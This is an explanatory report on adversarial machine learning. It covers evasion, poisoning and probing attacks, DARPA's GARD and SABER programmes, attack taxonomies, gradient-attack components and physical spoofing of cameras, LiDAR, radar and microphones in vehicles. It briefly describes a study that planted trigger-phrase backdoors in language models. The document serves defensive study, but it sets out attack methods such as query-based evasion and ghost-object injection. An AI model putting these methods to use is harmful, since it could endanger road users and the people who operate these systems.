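# Tactic-level defences against evasion, poisoning and probing of machine learning

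## Attacks on machine learning and the aim of defending against tactics

Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks on machine-learning systems and of defences against them. A machine-learning system learns its behaviour from examples rather than following rules written by a programmer. In the training phase, an algorithm adjusts a model's numerical parameters until its outputs fit a large set of examples, such as photographs paired with the names of the objects in them. In the inference phase, users or sensors supply new inputs and the trained model returns an answer for each. Attackers set out to break the assumption behind this method, which is that new inputs resemble the training examples and that nobody has tampered with either.

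Evasion means altering an input, or the scene that a sensor records, so that a trained model makes an error. *Defending Against Adversarial Artificial Intelligence* (2019), from the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), describes a well-known case in which researchers altered a stop sign's appearance so that a model mistook it for a 45 mph speed limit sign. The change would not have fooled a human driver. A car that acted on the model's error would accelerate past the sign.

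Poisoning means corrupting training data so that a model trained on it misbehaves. Often the attacker wants a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger the attacker chose. In 2025 researchers at the AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute trained language models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters and added 250 poisoned documents to the training text. This made models of every size produce gibberish in response to a trigger phrase, although the documents made up only about 0.00016% of the largest model's training text.

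Probing means querying a model to learn enough to evade it, copy it or extract information from it. At the MIT Spam Conference in January 2004, John Graham-Cumming showed that one machine-learning spam filter could defeat another by learning which words to add to a message to get it past the other filter. The attacker needs to know only how the target filter classifies enough trial messages, not how it works.

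### What the attacker knows and may change

A claim that a defence works means little without a threat model, which is a description of what the attacker wants, knows and can change. Attackers are usually divided by knowledge into white-box attackers, who know the model's internals, and black-box attackers, who see only its answers to queries. DARPA's 2019 call for research proposals, *Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD)*, added the blind attacker, who cannot send queries. A blind attacker typically prepares the attack on another model and hopes that it also works on the target.

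What the attacker can change usually takes the form of a perturbation budget, the largest change to an input that the threat model allows, under a stated measure of size. Write *x* for an image whose colour values run from 0 to 1, and *x′* for the altered image. The commonest budget limits the largest change to any single value:

max |*x′ᵢ* − *xᵢ*| ≤ ε, taken over all values *i*.

With ε = 8/255, an attack can change each pixel value by at most 8 of the 255 steps in an ordinary digital image, which a viewer will hardly notice. A sticker on a road sign exceeds this limit because it changes a few pixels a lot and leaves the rest unchanged, so it needs another measure, such as the area covered.

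*ARMOR++* (2026), which presents an attack on detectors of faked images, includes a test with this budget. The experimenters defended a detector with adversarial training. They retrained it on a mixture of images, half of them altered by projected gradient descent (PGD), a method that repeatedly takes small steps in whichever direction most increases the model's error. Against the retrained detector, a standard PGD attack had an attack success rate (the share of attempts that succeed) of 6.1%, while ARMOR++ had a rate of 19.8%. Nobody had tuned ARMOR++ to the defence, so the paper draws no broader conclusions about robustness from the test.

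An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defence it faces, and can give a very different result. *A LLM Assisted Exploitation of AI-Guardian* (2023) describes an attack built for AI-Guardian, a defence that a leading security conference had accepted. The attack made the official models give the attacker's chosen wrong answer 92% of the time and reduced their accuracy to zero. Its budget was large, at ε = 0.25, about eight times the one above. Adaptive attacks have also defeated many other published defences.

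A certified defence avoids this contest because it comes with a proof that no attack within a stated threat model can change a given prediction. For a model *f* and an input *x*, the proof shows that *f*(*x′*) = *f*(*x*) for every *x′* that the attack budget allows. The guarantee holds however ingenious the attacker is, but only within that budget. A certificate for ε = 8/255 does not cover the sticker, for example, because the sticker changes some pixels by more than that amount.

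### A road-sign service as the running example

Suppose a company runs a service that recognises road signs and obstacles from camera images and LiDAR point clouds, which are sets of three-dimensional points measured by timing laser pulses. The company retrains the service's model every month on recordings that vehicles send back. Customers can submit inputs through an online interface and receive the model's answers.

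In *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)*, DARPA programme manager Bastian (2025) marked eight points where an attacker can enter a pipeline of sensors, data and models. Each has a counterpart in the road-sign service.

| Where the attacker enters | What it could look like here | Kind of attack |
|---|---|---|
| Scene recorded for training | Altered signs on a road where vehicles collect data | Poisoning |
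| Sensor | A laser that creates false LiDAR points | Evasion, or poisoning if the recording reaches training |
| Link from sensor to data store | Changes to recordings on their way to the company | Poisoning |
| Database | An intruder who swaps the labels on stored images | Poisoning |
| Model under development | An intruder who edits the model's parameters | Tampering with the model, which Bastian counts as poisoning |
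| Data feed at inference | Interference with the live camera stream | Evasion |
| Query interface | Thousands of test images from a customer account | Probing |
| Scene at inference | A printed patch on a stop sign | Evasion, or the trigger for an earlier backdoor |

Some of these entries require breaking into a network or a database, which ordinary computer security deals with. Others require no break-in, since anyone can put a sticker on a sign or open a customer account. Because the model is retrained monthly, a sign that fools it in March may also be among its training examples in April.

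### The GARD programme

DARPA announced its programme Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD) in February 2019. According to the programme summary, DARPA's *GARD*, existing defences worked only against particular attacks. GARD therefore sought defences against broad categories of attack, and the call for proposals excluded research devoted solely to specific ones. DARPA planned for the programme to run for 48 months from a notional start in December 2019, with three phases that moved from single sensors to several sensors and then to mixed modalities.

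In its call, DARPA used adversarial training to show both what it wanted and what was missing. Adversarial training is general in that it aims to resist any algorithm that produces changes within the allowed size. But it protects only under the measure of size the defender chose beforehand, and attacks that work under another measure still succeed.

DARPA also set numerical goals. Let *N* be the accuracy of an undefended model when nobody attacks it, *P* its accuracy under attack, *B* the accuracy under attack with an existing defence, and *M* the accuracy under attack with the new one. The programme's two main scores were

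(*M* − *P*) / (*N* − *P*) and (*M* − *P*) / (*B* − *P*).

The first measure is the share of the lost accuracy that the new defence restores, and the second is the ratio of that share to the share restored by the existing defence. For images, the final-phase targets were more than 0.95 on the first measure and more than 3 on the second. If an attack cut accuracy from 90% to 10%, the defence would have to bring it back above 86% to meet the first target. For sound and video, the second target was 100. Even a defence that restores all the lost accuracy can reach that figure only if the existing defence restores less than a hundredth of it, so the target makes sense only if almost nothing yet worked for sound or video.

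The programme's research teams could test against published attacks but could not develop new attacks. A separate team was to add attacks to the testbed as they came out and adapt them to its scenarios. Such tests are weaker than an attack designed by an opponent who has studied a particular defence. The programme also left out data theft and model inversion (the recovery of training data from a model), so it dealt with probing only as a route to evasion.

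What GARD delivered to the public was mostly equipment for testing. DARPA (2021) announced the release of several resources in December of that year:

- Armory, a testbed from the company Two Six Technologies, runs attacks against defences in set scenarios. According to the project description in Ecosyste.ms' *armory-testbed*, attacks and defences share a standard form so that a tester can exchange one for another. The original version now serves only GARD's own participants, and Two Six Labs' *Armory-library* has replaced it for everyone else.
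- The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART) is a Python library of attacks and defences. It began outside GARD, and the programme paid for its further development.
- APRICOT is a set of photographs of printed adversarial patches in real places. The patches aim to make object detectors report things that are not there; *APRICOT* (2019) describes ten target classes and three detectors. The set has 1,011 images of sixty patches, by the count in *Segment and Complete* (2021).
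- A repository from Google Research contains defences already known to be broken, on which people can practise finding faults.

Armory's published baselines show why such equipment is useful. In its *Audio ASR Baseline Evaluation*, a defence raised the share of words a speech recogniser got wrong from 10% to 13% on clean recordings, and from 27% to 36% under one attack. A buyer who assumed the defended model was better would have ended up with the worse system, though these are reference runs and not GARD's final results.

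GARD's final scores against its own targets do not appear to be public, so outsiders cannot tell how close it came to a defence against broad categories of attack. DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* reported that the programme was to wind down in fiscal 2024 and that some of its tools had gone to the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office. Matt Turek, deputy director of the DARPA office in charge, said the programme had built state-of-the-art defences against both physical attacks and added noise, but he gave no figures.

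Its successor, Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER), will not settle the matter. DARPA opened it to proposals in March 2025 as a 24-month programme to build a red team, a group that plays the attacker. The reason, according to DARPA's *SABER*, was that nobody had practically demonstrated these attacks in operational settings and the risk to deployed systems remained largely unknown. The exercises use a ground vehicle with cameras and LiDAR, much like the sensors of the road-sign service, and then a drone. DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) says the programme "is not interested in defense", and its main score measures how badly, quickly and cheaply the red team can degrade a system. Participants need DARPA's approval before they publish. Kitware (2026), a software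 company, announced a two-year SABER contract in May 2026, so the work is still under way, and no results appear to be public.

### When a common defence is possible

One reason for GARD's aim is the pace of new attacks. DARPA's call described an arms race in which each defence prompts an attack that gets round it, and a defender who responds to attacks one at a time is always behind. But new attacks may rely on the same steps as earlier ones. An attacker who can reach the road-sign model only through its online interface has to send queries to learn from its answers, whatever algorithm picks the queries, and one who wants to plant a backdoor through the vehicles' recordings has to get examples into the training set. A defence against such a step could also stop unpublished attacks.

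A tactic is a way of attacking that many specific attacks share. It may be as broad as evasion or as narrow as sending many near-identical queries. A tactic-level defence acts on a shared step, which is something that every attack using the tactic must do or can avoid only at some disadvantage to the attacker.

The objection is that a broad category may have no single weakness to act on. Evasion covers faint noise across a whole image, a strip of tape on a speed limit sign and false points in a LiDAR cloud. In each case the model gives a wrong answer, but a defence against wrong answers in general would be a model that makes no mistakes. DARPA's call cited theoretical work suggesting that attacks on deep neural networks may be inevitable. In Open Source Initiative's *How to secure AI systems*, Bruce Draper, who later managed GARD, described a game of cat and mouse and doubted that any one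 defence would stay perfect forever. He hoped instead that shared tools would spread each new defence quickly, a much more modest aim than that of 2019.

The objection is strong against treating evasion as a single tactic, and weaker against narrower tactics. Even with narrower tactics, a step found in every published attack may be only a habit. For example, attackers may send near-identical queries from one account simply because nobody has stopped them. Let *c* be the difficulty of an attack that uses the usual step, and *c′* the difficulty of the easiest route that avoids it, where difficulty includes money, time and a lower chance of success. A defence that blocks the step completely adds only *c′* − *c* to the attacker's difficulty. If the attacker can get round the block with just a second customer account, the defence adds almost nothing, however well it scored against earlier attacks.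 If the attacker must instead give up querying and work without the model's responses, the defence may add a lot. A tactic-level defence therefore needs a shared step that is hard to avoid, even for attackers who know that the defender is watching for it.

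## Classifying attacks by the steps they share

Researchers and standards bodies have classified attacks on machine learning for several purposes, such as agreeing on vocabulary, checking a system for overlooked risks and recording incidents. A defender who wants one defence to work against many attacks needs a class in which every attack has to go through the same step. Some classes in the published taxonomies meet this condition, but others group attacks that share only a motive or a result, which leaves a defence no common step to block.

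### Influence, specificity and security violation

Much of today's vocabulary goes back to Marco Barreno, Blaine Nelson and colleagues, who proposed a taxonomy in *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (2006) and developed it in *The Security of Machine Learning* (2010). They were thinking mainly of spam filters and intrusion detectors, which separate harmful inputs from normal ones, and they sorted attacks in three ways:

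- Influence: a causative attack changes the training data and, through it, the model. An exploratory attack leaves training alone and works on the finished model, for instance by probing it.
- Specificity: a targeted attack concerns one input or a small set of inputs. An indiscriminate attack can succeed with any input from a wide class. Barreno and colleagues treated this as a sliding scale.
- Security violation: an integrity attack gets harmful inputs accepted as normal. An availability attack causes so many errors of every kind that the system becomes useless. Later versions of the scheme added attacks on privacy, which extract information from the model.

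The original scheme has eight classes, because it classifies attacks by three properties with two values each. The 2010 paper illustrates one class with a dictionary attack on SpamBayes, a spam filter. The attacker sends messages containing many ordinary words. The filter learns to treat these words as signs of spam and rejects legitimate mail too, until the user turns it off. This attack is causative, indiscriminate and aimed at availability. Graham-Cumming's search for words that get a spam message past a filter is exploratory and aimed at integrity.

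Causative attacks share a step, because the attacker has to get altered examples into the training set. A defence can inspect new examples, reject some or limit how much any one of them affects the model. Exploratory attacks have no such shared step, because they are grouped by the fact that the attacker does not alter the training data. Sending the road-sign service 10,000 queries and taping over a sign without ever having used the service are both exploratory attacks, and it is hard to think of a single defence that would hinder both.

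Knowing an attack's specificity can help in choosing a defence. Barreno and colleagues suggested randomisation as a possible defence against targeted attacks. A targeted attack depends on the exact position of the model's boundary between classes near one input, so small random shifts of the boundary are more likely to spoil it than an attack that can use any of thousands of inputs. The security violation describes only the outcome. It helps a company decide which attacks would hurt most, but two attacks with the same outcome may have nothing else in common.

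### The attacker's capabilities in the NIST taxonomy

In March 2025, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a new edition of its taxonomy, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025). It covers both predictive systems, such as the road-sign model, and generative ones, such as chatbots. OECD's *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2026), an entry in a policy catalogue, lists the main sorting criteria: the learning method, the stage of the system's life at which the attack happens, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge.

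The goals for predictive systems are close to Barreno's security violations: loss of availability, integrity and privacy. Separating capabilities from goals is the larger improvement for a defender. Capabilities include control over training data, control over a finished model's inputs, and query access to the model. An attacker has to obtain each of these, and the system's owner can often make that harder.

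Whether a capability counts as a shared step depends on who controls it. The company that runs the road-sign service decides who may open an account, how many queries an account may send and how much detail each answer contains, so it can act at the query-access step. It cannot control who puts a sticker on a road sign. Control over inputs is just as necessary for that attack, but the company can respond only after a camera has recorded the altered sign.

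An attacker's knowledge is a less useful criterion for the defender because the company cannot see what an attacker knows. Someone who has obtained a copy of the model can prepare an attack without leaving a trace in the company's logs. Knowledge still belongs in a threat model because it determines which steps an attacker can skip. A white-box attacker, for example, does not need to query the service.

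### Objectives and techniques in ATLAS

*ATLAS* (2026), a public knowledge base from the US non-profit research organisation MITRE, covers attacks from the first search for information to the final damage. In ATLAS, a "tactic" is an objective, such as gaining access to a model, and a "technique" is a means of reaching it. So far, this report has used "tactic" to mean something closer to an ATLAS technique.

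The July 2026 release has 16 of these objectives. Fourteen come from ATT&CK, MITRE's older catalogue of attacks on computer networks, according to *What Is MITRE ATLAS?*, a guide from the training company CyberDefenders. The other two are AI Model Access and AI Attack Staging. The same guide counted about 101 techniques and 57 case studies in the May 2026 release.

The techniques change much faster than the objectives. MITRE added the newest objective, Lateral Movement (getting from one part of the victim's systems to another), in October 2025. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports that ATLAS is now released monthly and that one project with industry contributed more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques. A company that matches its defences to ATLAS entries has to record which release it used.

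Although the objectives change slowly, they are not good classes for a defender. AI Attack Staging, for example, includes training a substitute model, poisoning the target and preparing altered inputs. All three tailor an attack to its target, but they have no step in common. MITRE also notes that attackers can do some of this work offline, which makes it difficult to counter.

Techniques vary in how much their attacks have in common. Training Data Poisoning covers adding, removing or changing examples, altering labels, and interfering with feedback or data collection. All of these methods must change what the training algorithm receives, so a defender knows where to look. Evade AI Model is a much looser category. It includes both malware that gets past an AI-based virus scanner and a deepfake that gets its maker through a biometric login. MITRE rates both techniques "Realized", the highest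 level on its maturity scale. The rating gives some indication of how urgent they are, but not of how to stop them.

ATLAS is most helpful when it records attacks as sequences. In a 2020 case described by CyberDefenders, Microsoft's red team attacked an internal model that decided on requests for cloud resources. The team queried the model until it could build a working copy, found inputs that the copy got wrong, and used them to make the real model approve requests it should have refused. A defender could have seen the initial queries and the final requests, but not the search for bad inputs, which the team ran on its copy.

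Comparing many such sequences shows which steps recur. Query access is one of them. An older version of the ATLAS data, in a copy kept by CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, lists three uses for it: learning about the model, preparing and checking an attack, and delivering the harmful input. Attackers with quite different objectives can therefore use the same point in the system, which is often hard to see in a table arranged by objective.

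### Taking gradient attacks apart

All three taxonomies classify projected gradient descent (PGD) as one evasion method among many. *The Space of Adversarial Strategies* (Sheatsley, Pauley and colleagues, 2022) examines the steps within the methods. It covers attacks that, like PGD, follow the model's gradients, which measure how a small change in each input value would affect the output.

They divided each attack into a surface and a traveler. The surface determines which direction looks most damaging from any given point. It has up to four layers:

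- The model Jacobian, **J**, records how strongly each input value affects the score of each class. For an image with *d* values and a model with *k* classes, it has *d* × *k* entries.
- The loss, *L*, is a single number for how wrong the model is. Its gradient depends on the Jacobian through the chain rule: ∂*L*/∂*x* = ∂*L*/∂*f*(*x*) · **J**.
- A saliency map, which is optional, is a rule for choosing the input values most worth changing.
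- The norm fits the step to the measure of size in the perturbation budget. Under ℓ∞, which limits the largest single change, every value moves by the same amount. Under ℓ₂, the ordinary straight-line distance, values with larger gradients move further. Under ℓ₀, which counts the values changed, only the most influential value moves.

The traveler determines how the attack moves from point to point:

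- A random restart shifts the input by a random amount before the first step, which makes the attack less likely to get stuck in a poor region.
- A change of variables keeps every altered value valid. The attacker searches over a new variable *w* and sets the altered image to ½(tanh(*w*) + 1), which always lies between 0 and 1.
- The optimiser is the rule for taking steps. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) steps along the gradient, while Adam adjusts the step size separately for each value.

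PGD and the Carlini-Wagner attack, two of the standard methods for testing defences, differ in five of these seven components.

| Component | PGD | Carlini-Wagner |
|---|---|---|
| Model Jacobian | Used | Used |
| Loss | Cross-entropy, a common training loss | A custom loss that adds the size of the change to the correct class's remaining lead |
| Saliency map | None | None |
| Norm | ℓ∞ | ℓ₂ |
| Random restart | Yes | No |
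| Change of variables | No | Yes |
| Optimiser | SGD | Adam |

Choosing freely between the two columns in the five rows where they differ gives 2⁵ = 32 attacks, 30 of which are neither PGD nor Carlini-Wagner. Sheatsley and colleagues did this on a larger scale, combining four losses, three saliency maps, three norms and four optimisers, with the random restart and the change of variables each optional. This gives 4 × 3 × 3 × 4 × 2 × 2 = 576 attacks, of which eight corresponded to methods already in use and 568 were new.

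They ran the attacks on seven datasets: one of phishing websites, two of network intrusions, one of malware and three of small images. There were three threat models, one for each norm, in which the attacker's budget covered computing time as well as the size of the change:

budget = size of the change + θ × computing time.

The weight θ ranged from 0, where time doesn't count, to 2. The attackers had full access to the model. Their attacks were what researchers call "untargeted", meaning that any wrong answer counted as a success. Barreno uses "targeted" differently, for attacks on particular inputs.

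To compare the attacks, Sheatsley and colleagues plotted the model's accuracy under each one as the attack's budget grew. They built the curve of an imaginary best attack from the lowest accuracy that any attack reached at each budget. Real attacks ranked higher the closer their curves lay to this one. None of the 576 attacks matched the best curve at every budget.

New attacks beat the familiar ones even within their own categories. On images of handwritten digits, the experimenters measured the budget each attack needed to bring accuracy below 1%. The best new ℓ₂ attack needed half the budget of Carlini-Wagner, and 68 of the 189 new ℓ₂ attacks beat both Carlini-Wagner and DeepFool, another standard method. PGD ranked 49th among 192 ℓ∞ attacks, but it was closer to the best than that rank suggests. It needed a budget of 0.29 on the paper's normalised scale, compared with 0.22 for the best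 attack.

The ranking of attacks also changed with the data. Under ℓ∞, the ranking on handwritten digits carried over almost perfectly to pictures of clothing, and the ranking on one network-intrusion dataset carried over to the other. The ranking on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, did not carry over to any other dataset under any norm. Sheatsley and colleagues attribute this to the number of values in each image, which is about four times the number in the digit and clothing pictures. Photographs of road signs have even more values, so the company could not safely rely on a ranking from any of these experiments.

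Single components were only slightly more predictable. The change of variables hurt in all 86 comparisons where it made a statistically significant difference. Random restarts helped in 51 of 83, but they mostly hurt under ℓ₀, where the budget counts changed pixels and a random shift of the whole image uses up most of it.

Adversarial training changed the ranking of attacks further. In one ℓ₂ setting with the handwritten digits, the ten best attacks on an ordinary model had a median rank of 445th out of 576 on a model retrained with PGD. Relatively few components were responsible, as only 334 of 1,690 comparisons between components shifted by 10% or more. The largest shift was on CIFAR-10, where attacks using cross-entropy gained a great deal against the retrained model. Sheatsley and colleagues suggest that this is partly because the retraining used the same loss.

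Someone who tests a defence against PGD with PGD and Carlini-Wagner has therefore tried two of 576 combinations, and perhaps not the ones that matter for their data. Testing with the attacks that worked best before the defence was added is little better. The experiments compared attacks with one another, so they do not show how many of the 568 new attacks would defeat a particular defence. They also covered only small digital changes by white-box attackers, so the results do not apply to stickers or false sensor signals. Within those limits, they are good evidence that well-known attacks are a poor sample of possible ones.

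The decomposition also shows that all 576 attacks share a step, because every surface starts from the Jacobian. Making gradients useless to the attacker is not a sufficient defence, however, because the step is fairly easy to replace. Sheatsley and colleagues mention that an attacker can substitute an approximation for the part of the model that blocks the gradient, or take the gradient from another model trained on similar data and rely on the altered input to fool both.

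### One attack on the road-sign service

Suppose an attacker opens a customer account with the road-sign service and uploads a photograph of a stop sign with a small pattern drawn on it. The service returns "stop sign" with a score of 0.98. The attacker alters the pattern a little, sees the score drop to 0.97, and continues from there. After several thousand uploads the service returns "speed limit". The attacker then prints the pattern and sticks it on a real stop sign.

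| Scheme | How it classifies the attack | Where a defence could act |
|---|---|---|
| Barreno and colleagues | Exploratory, targeted, against integrity | The model's boundary near this sign |
| NIST | At deployment, against integrity, by a black-box attacker with query access and control over inputs | Query access |
| ATLAS | Establish an account, gain access to the model, prepare altered data, evade the model | Any link in the chain that the company can see |
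| Sheatsley and colleagues | A surface estimated from the service's scores, since the Jacobian is unavailable, and an optimiser that picks the next pattern | The scores from which the attacker estimates the surface |

NIST's capabilities and the ATLAS sequence both point to the queries, and the decomposition into surface and traveler explains why there are so many. An attacker who doesn't know the model's Jacobian has to find out by trial which changes lower the score, and each trial must stay close to the last for the comparison to be meaningful. This results in thousands of near-identical uploads. An attacker who switched algorithms would still have to send them, or else make more queries or accept a less reliable result.

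The classification can also change without the attacker doing anything more. If the company uses its current model to label the recordings that vehicles send back, pictures of the altered stop sign may enter next month's training set as speed limit signs. The attack then becomes causative in Barreno's terms, and ATLAS would count it as poisoning if the attacker had planned it. A defence at the query interface would be too late by then, but a check on new training examples could still catch the mislabelled pictures.

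### How fine a tactic should be

ATLAS's Evade AI Model, like evasion as a whole, is too broad to serve as a tactic in the defender's sense, because a printed pattern, a deepfake and a disguised virus have only the model's wrong answer in common. Even dividing the class by application gives defenders something to act on. Disguised malware must still be able to do its damage, as CyberDefenders' account of such attacks points out, so a defender can run the file in isolation and watch what it does. A printed pattern must instead survive changes of distance, angle and light, and attacks on other sensors have their own physical requirements.

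PGD on its own is too narrow a category. Without its random restart, it becomes an older attack, the basic iterative method. In the experiments on handwritten digits, the older attack brought the model's accuracy below 1% with a budget of 0.28, compared with 0.29 for PGD. A defence that worked only by disrupting the restart would not have made the attacker's task any harder, so *c′* − *c* would have been zero or slightly negative.

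The comparison suggests that two attacks belong to the same tactic if they share a step and an attacker can easily switch between them. A defence against only one of them then does little good, so the class should include both. If the attacks share no step, the class is too wide. In the road-sign example, the class of attacks that send many near-identical queries meets both conditions.

The rule does not always give a single answer, since an attacker may be able to switch easily between attacks that share no steps. The person with the sticker could train a substitute model on public photographs of road signs and develop the pattern on that model, without ever opening an account. How easy this is depends on how often a pattern made for one model also fools another. If it often does, monitoring queries will not detect the attack, and the company also needs a defence that acts on the printed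 pattern when a camera captures it.

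## Tactics that recur across sensors and applications

An attacker might make an obstacle disappear from either the camera images or the LiDAR point clouds that the road-sign service uses. One defence can cover both sensors only if the attacks share a step as well as a result. Whether they do depends on how each sensor produces its data and where an attacker can interfere: at the object, along the signal's path, in the sensor or in the digital data.

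### How sensors turn the world into data

A camera focuses light onto a grid of detectors, which record its brightness and colour as numbers. An attacker can change the object with a printed patch, or change the light on its way to the lens with a projector or laser. Sound can also interfere with the hardware. Many cameras contain motion sensors to correct for shaking, and *A Survey of Wireless Sensing Security from a Role-Based View* (Geng, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack in which sound made such a sensor register movement that had not happened. The camera compensated for the false movement, which blurred the picture and caused the model to misclassify the objects in it.

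If an infrared pulse from a LiDAR comes back after time *t*, the surface that reflected it is at distance *d* = *ct*/2, where *c* is the speed of light. An error of one nanosecond therefore moves a point by about 15 cm. An attacker can put an object with a misleading shape or a reflective surface in the scene, or send laser pulses that the receiver records as echoes. Electromagnetic interference can also act on the sensor's electronics, according to Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a review of 121 papers on attacks against the sensors of autonomous vehicles. (SoK is short for "systematisation of knowledge".)

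Car radars send out radio waves, usually in chirps whose frequency rises steadily. By the time an echo returns, the outgoing chirp has reached a higher frequency. The radar calculates the object's distance *d* from the difference between the two frequencies, *f* = 2*Sd*/*c*, where *S* is the rate at which the chirp's frequency rises and *c* is the speed of light. Changes in the echo from one chirp to the next give the object's speed. An attacker can therefore change the apparent distance by reflecting the chirp with a shifted frequency, and Geng and colleagues report that one device did this from up to 100 metres away. Other attackers cover the object with specially made surfaces, or transmit enough power at the radar's frequencies to swamp the receiver.

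Microphones turn changes in air pressure into a voltage, which a converter samples thousands of times a second. The obvious attack is to play an altered sound, but an attacker can also exploit the microphone's hardware. Some microphones respond to ultrasound, which people cannot hear, and DolphinAttack used it to give commands to voice assistants. Ultrasonic parking sensors also use sound, but they measure distance by timing echoes, as LiDAR does with light.

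A radio receiver turns the voltage in its antenna into a stream of numbers that describe the signal's strength and phase. A person's movements change the Wi-Fi signals in a room, so a model can recognise gestures from these numbers. Radio-frequency fingerprinting identifies a transmitter by small irregularities in its hardware. A satellite-navigation receiver calculates its position from the arrival times of several signals. Attackers can change a signal's path with reflecting surfaces or transmit signals of their own.

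Once any of these measurements is digitized, an attacker who has broken into the computer can change it directly, and the physics of the sensor no longer matters.

### The same effects in different sensors

*SoK* (Khan, Islam and Hasan, 2026), a second review with the same short title, covers 48 studies of attacks on vehicle perception and groups the attacks into 20 methods. Many of these methods produce the same few effects, as do attacks on sensors outside vehicles.

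| Tactic | Camera | LiDAR | Radar | Microphone or ultrasonic sensor | Radio receiver |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hide an object | A printed patch stops a detector from finding an object | Laser pulses mask real echoes | Reflective tags stop a detector from finding an object | | |
| Create a false object | A printed patch makes a detector report an object that is not there | Timed laser pulses produce a ghost vehicle | A device adds reflections of people who are not there | Ultrasound delivers a voice command that nobody spoke | |
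| Change an object's apparent class | Stickers make a model misread a road sign | Cardboard and signs make a model mislabel parts of the scene | Interference pulses make a model misidentify a target | Ultrasound changes what a speech recogniser hears in a user's words | Transmitted signals change the gesture that a Wi-Fi system reports |
| Overwhelm the sensor | Strong light distorts the image | Electromagnetic interference switches the sensor off | Jamming drowns out the echoes | Continuous ultrasound stops parking sensors from detecting obstacles | Interference causes gaps in the Wi-Fi data that a model needs |
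| Plant a trigger | Traffic cones trigger errors in lane detection | Poisoned training data plants a backdoor in a detector | | Sounds like those of the surroundings trigger a backdoor | A radio pattern triggers errors in fingerprinting |

The camera and LiDAR cases come from Zhang and colleagues, except for the traffic cones, which Khan and colleagues describe. The other cases come from Geng and colleagues, who reviewed more than 200 publications. An empty cell does not mean the attack is impossible.

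In experiments, the attack on Wi-Fi gesture recognition succeeded more than 70% of the time, and the backdoor in radio fingerprinting more than 95% of the time. The device that adds reflections of absent people, by contrast, was meant to protect households from radar tracking.

The reviews sometimes disagree about what researchers have already done. Zhang and colleagues list the use of false LiDAR signals to change an object's class as an overlooked possibility, while Khan and colleagues cite two papers in which interfering with a LiDAR caused a vehicle to be misclassified.

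The rows don't separate attacks cleanly either. Jamming a parking sensor also hides whatever is behind the car. Forged satellite signals fit none of the rows, because they falsify the vehicle's estimate of its own position rather than its estimate of an object.

### From a false reading to a crash

A false reading does no physical harm unless the vehicle acts on it. Zhang and colleagues drew a System Error Propagation Graph for each attack to trace how a false reading leads to harm. Its nodes are the attack, the resulting errors inside the vehicle and the physical consequences. Each link has a condition that must hold for the error to pass on. Nodes also have attributes, including precision (how exactly the attacker controls the error), continuity (how reliably it lasts from frame to frame) and the distance between the error and the vehicle.

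In one example, an attacker uses false LiDAR points to create a ghost car and make the victim vehicle brake hard. Creating a ghost within 5 metres of the vehicle is difficult against modern LiDARs and robust detectors, so the attacker may do better with a moving ghost farther away. If the ghost lasts for several frames, the tracking software treats it as a moving vehicle, and the prediction software may predict that its path will cross the victim's. The planning software then brakes to avoid the predicted collision.

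Most of the eight findings from the graphs on whether such attacks are feasible concern obstacles for the attacker. Weather, lighting and not knowing the victim's exact equipment all reduce precision. Attacks are also hard to sustain. In one study, keeping up a prediction error for six frames was much harder than causing it in one. Nearby objects are harder to fake or hide because they fill more pixels and return more LiDAR points. Some errors, such as a misread sign or a delayed detection, cause a collision only in particular traffic situations.

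Many experiments also use simpler software than real vehicles do. Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving system, uses its vulnerable neural predictor only for close objects on roads without clear lane markings. In another attack, small errors about a parked car make the predictor forecast that it will move. This attack would fail against Apollo, which would make no prediction for a stationary car.

Tracking and prediction can help the attacker by amplifying a small detection error, as they do with the distant ghost car. An error in the vehicle's own estimated position can also help the attacker, because it can spread to detection, prediction and planning, which all use that estimate.

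Persistence also matters for surveillance cameras. Dela Cruz, Santos and Navarro (2026), in *Physical Adversarial Attacks on AI Surveillance Systems*, note that hiding a person for one frame may achieve little if the system detects them in the next. A subtler attack might leave the person visible but make the system assign them the wrong identity for a long time. A single-frame success rate can therefore overstate the danger of the first attack and miss the second.

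Fifteen specialists each checked one of Zhang and colleagues' graphs, for a paper they had written or knew well. On every measure of correctness, at least 90% rated the graph correct or largely correct, but only 53% were satisfied with how it represented uncertainty. The graphs contain no probabilities, so they show what an attack requires but not how likely it is to work.

### Twelve overlooked routes

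Zhang and colleagues also used the graphs to find 12 attack routes that earlier research had missed. Some apply a known camera attack to LiDAR, and others coordinate attacks on several sensors or use false objects to exploit the planning software. One uses a sequence of attacks, for example to keep a vehicle stuck at a junction.

They tested three of the 12 on nuScenes, a public set of recorded drives, with separate programs for detection, tracking and prediction:

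- Changing labels: they switched a nearby car's label to "motorcycle" for half a second. The tracker dropped the car's history and started again, which left the predictor with too little data to forecast the car's movement.
- Delaying a sensor: they held back the LiDAR data by one second. The detector, which combined camera and LiDAR data, missed a vehicle only 10 metres ahead.
- Shifting the vehicle's position: they added an error of less than a metre to its own estimated position. In one case, the predictor then wrongly forecast that another vehicle would accelerate towards it.

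In each test, they inserted the error directly into the data instead of carrying out the physical attack meant to cause it. The results show that the later software can pass on such errors, but not that an attacker on a real road could cause them with the necessary timing and precision. The other nine routes remain proposals.

### Attacks on sensor fusion

Many vehicles combine data from several sensors, a technique called fusion, which is an obvious defence against attacks on just one. If a laser removes an obstacle from the LiDAR data, the camera may still detect it. Benchmarks cited by Zhang and colleagues confirm that fusion makes systems more robust to such attacks. However, Zhang and colleagues reviewed 59 attacks on detection or localisation, and researchers had tested only 4 of them against a system with fusion. The other 55 may therefore work less well in practice than the published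 results suggest.

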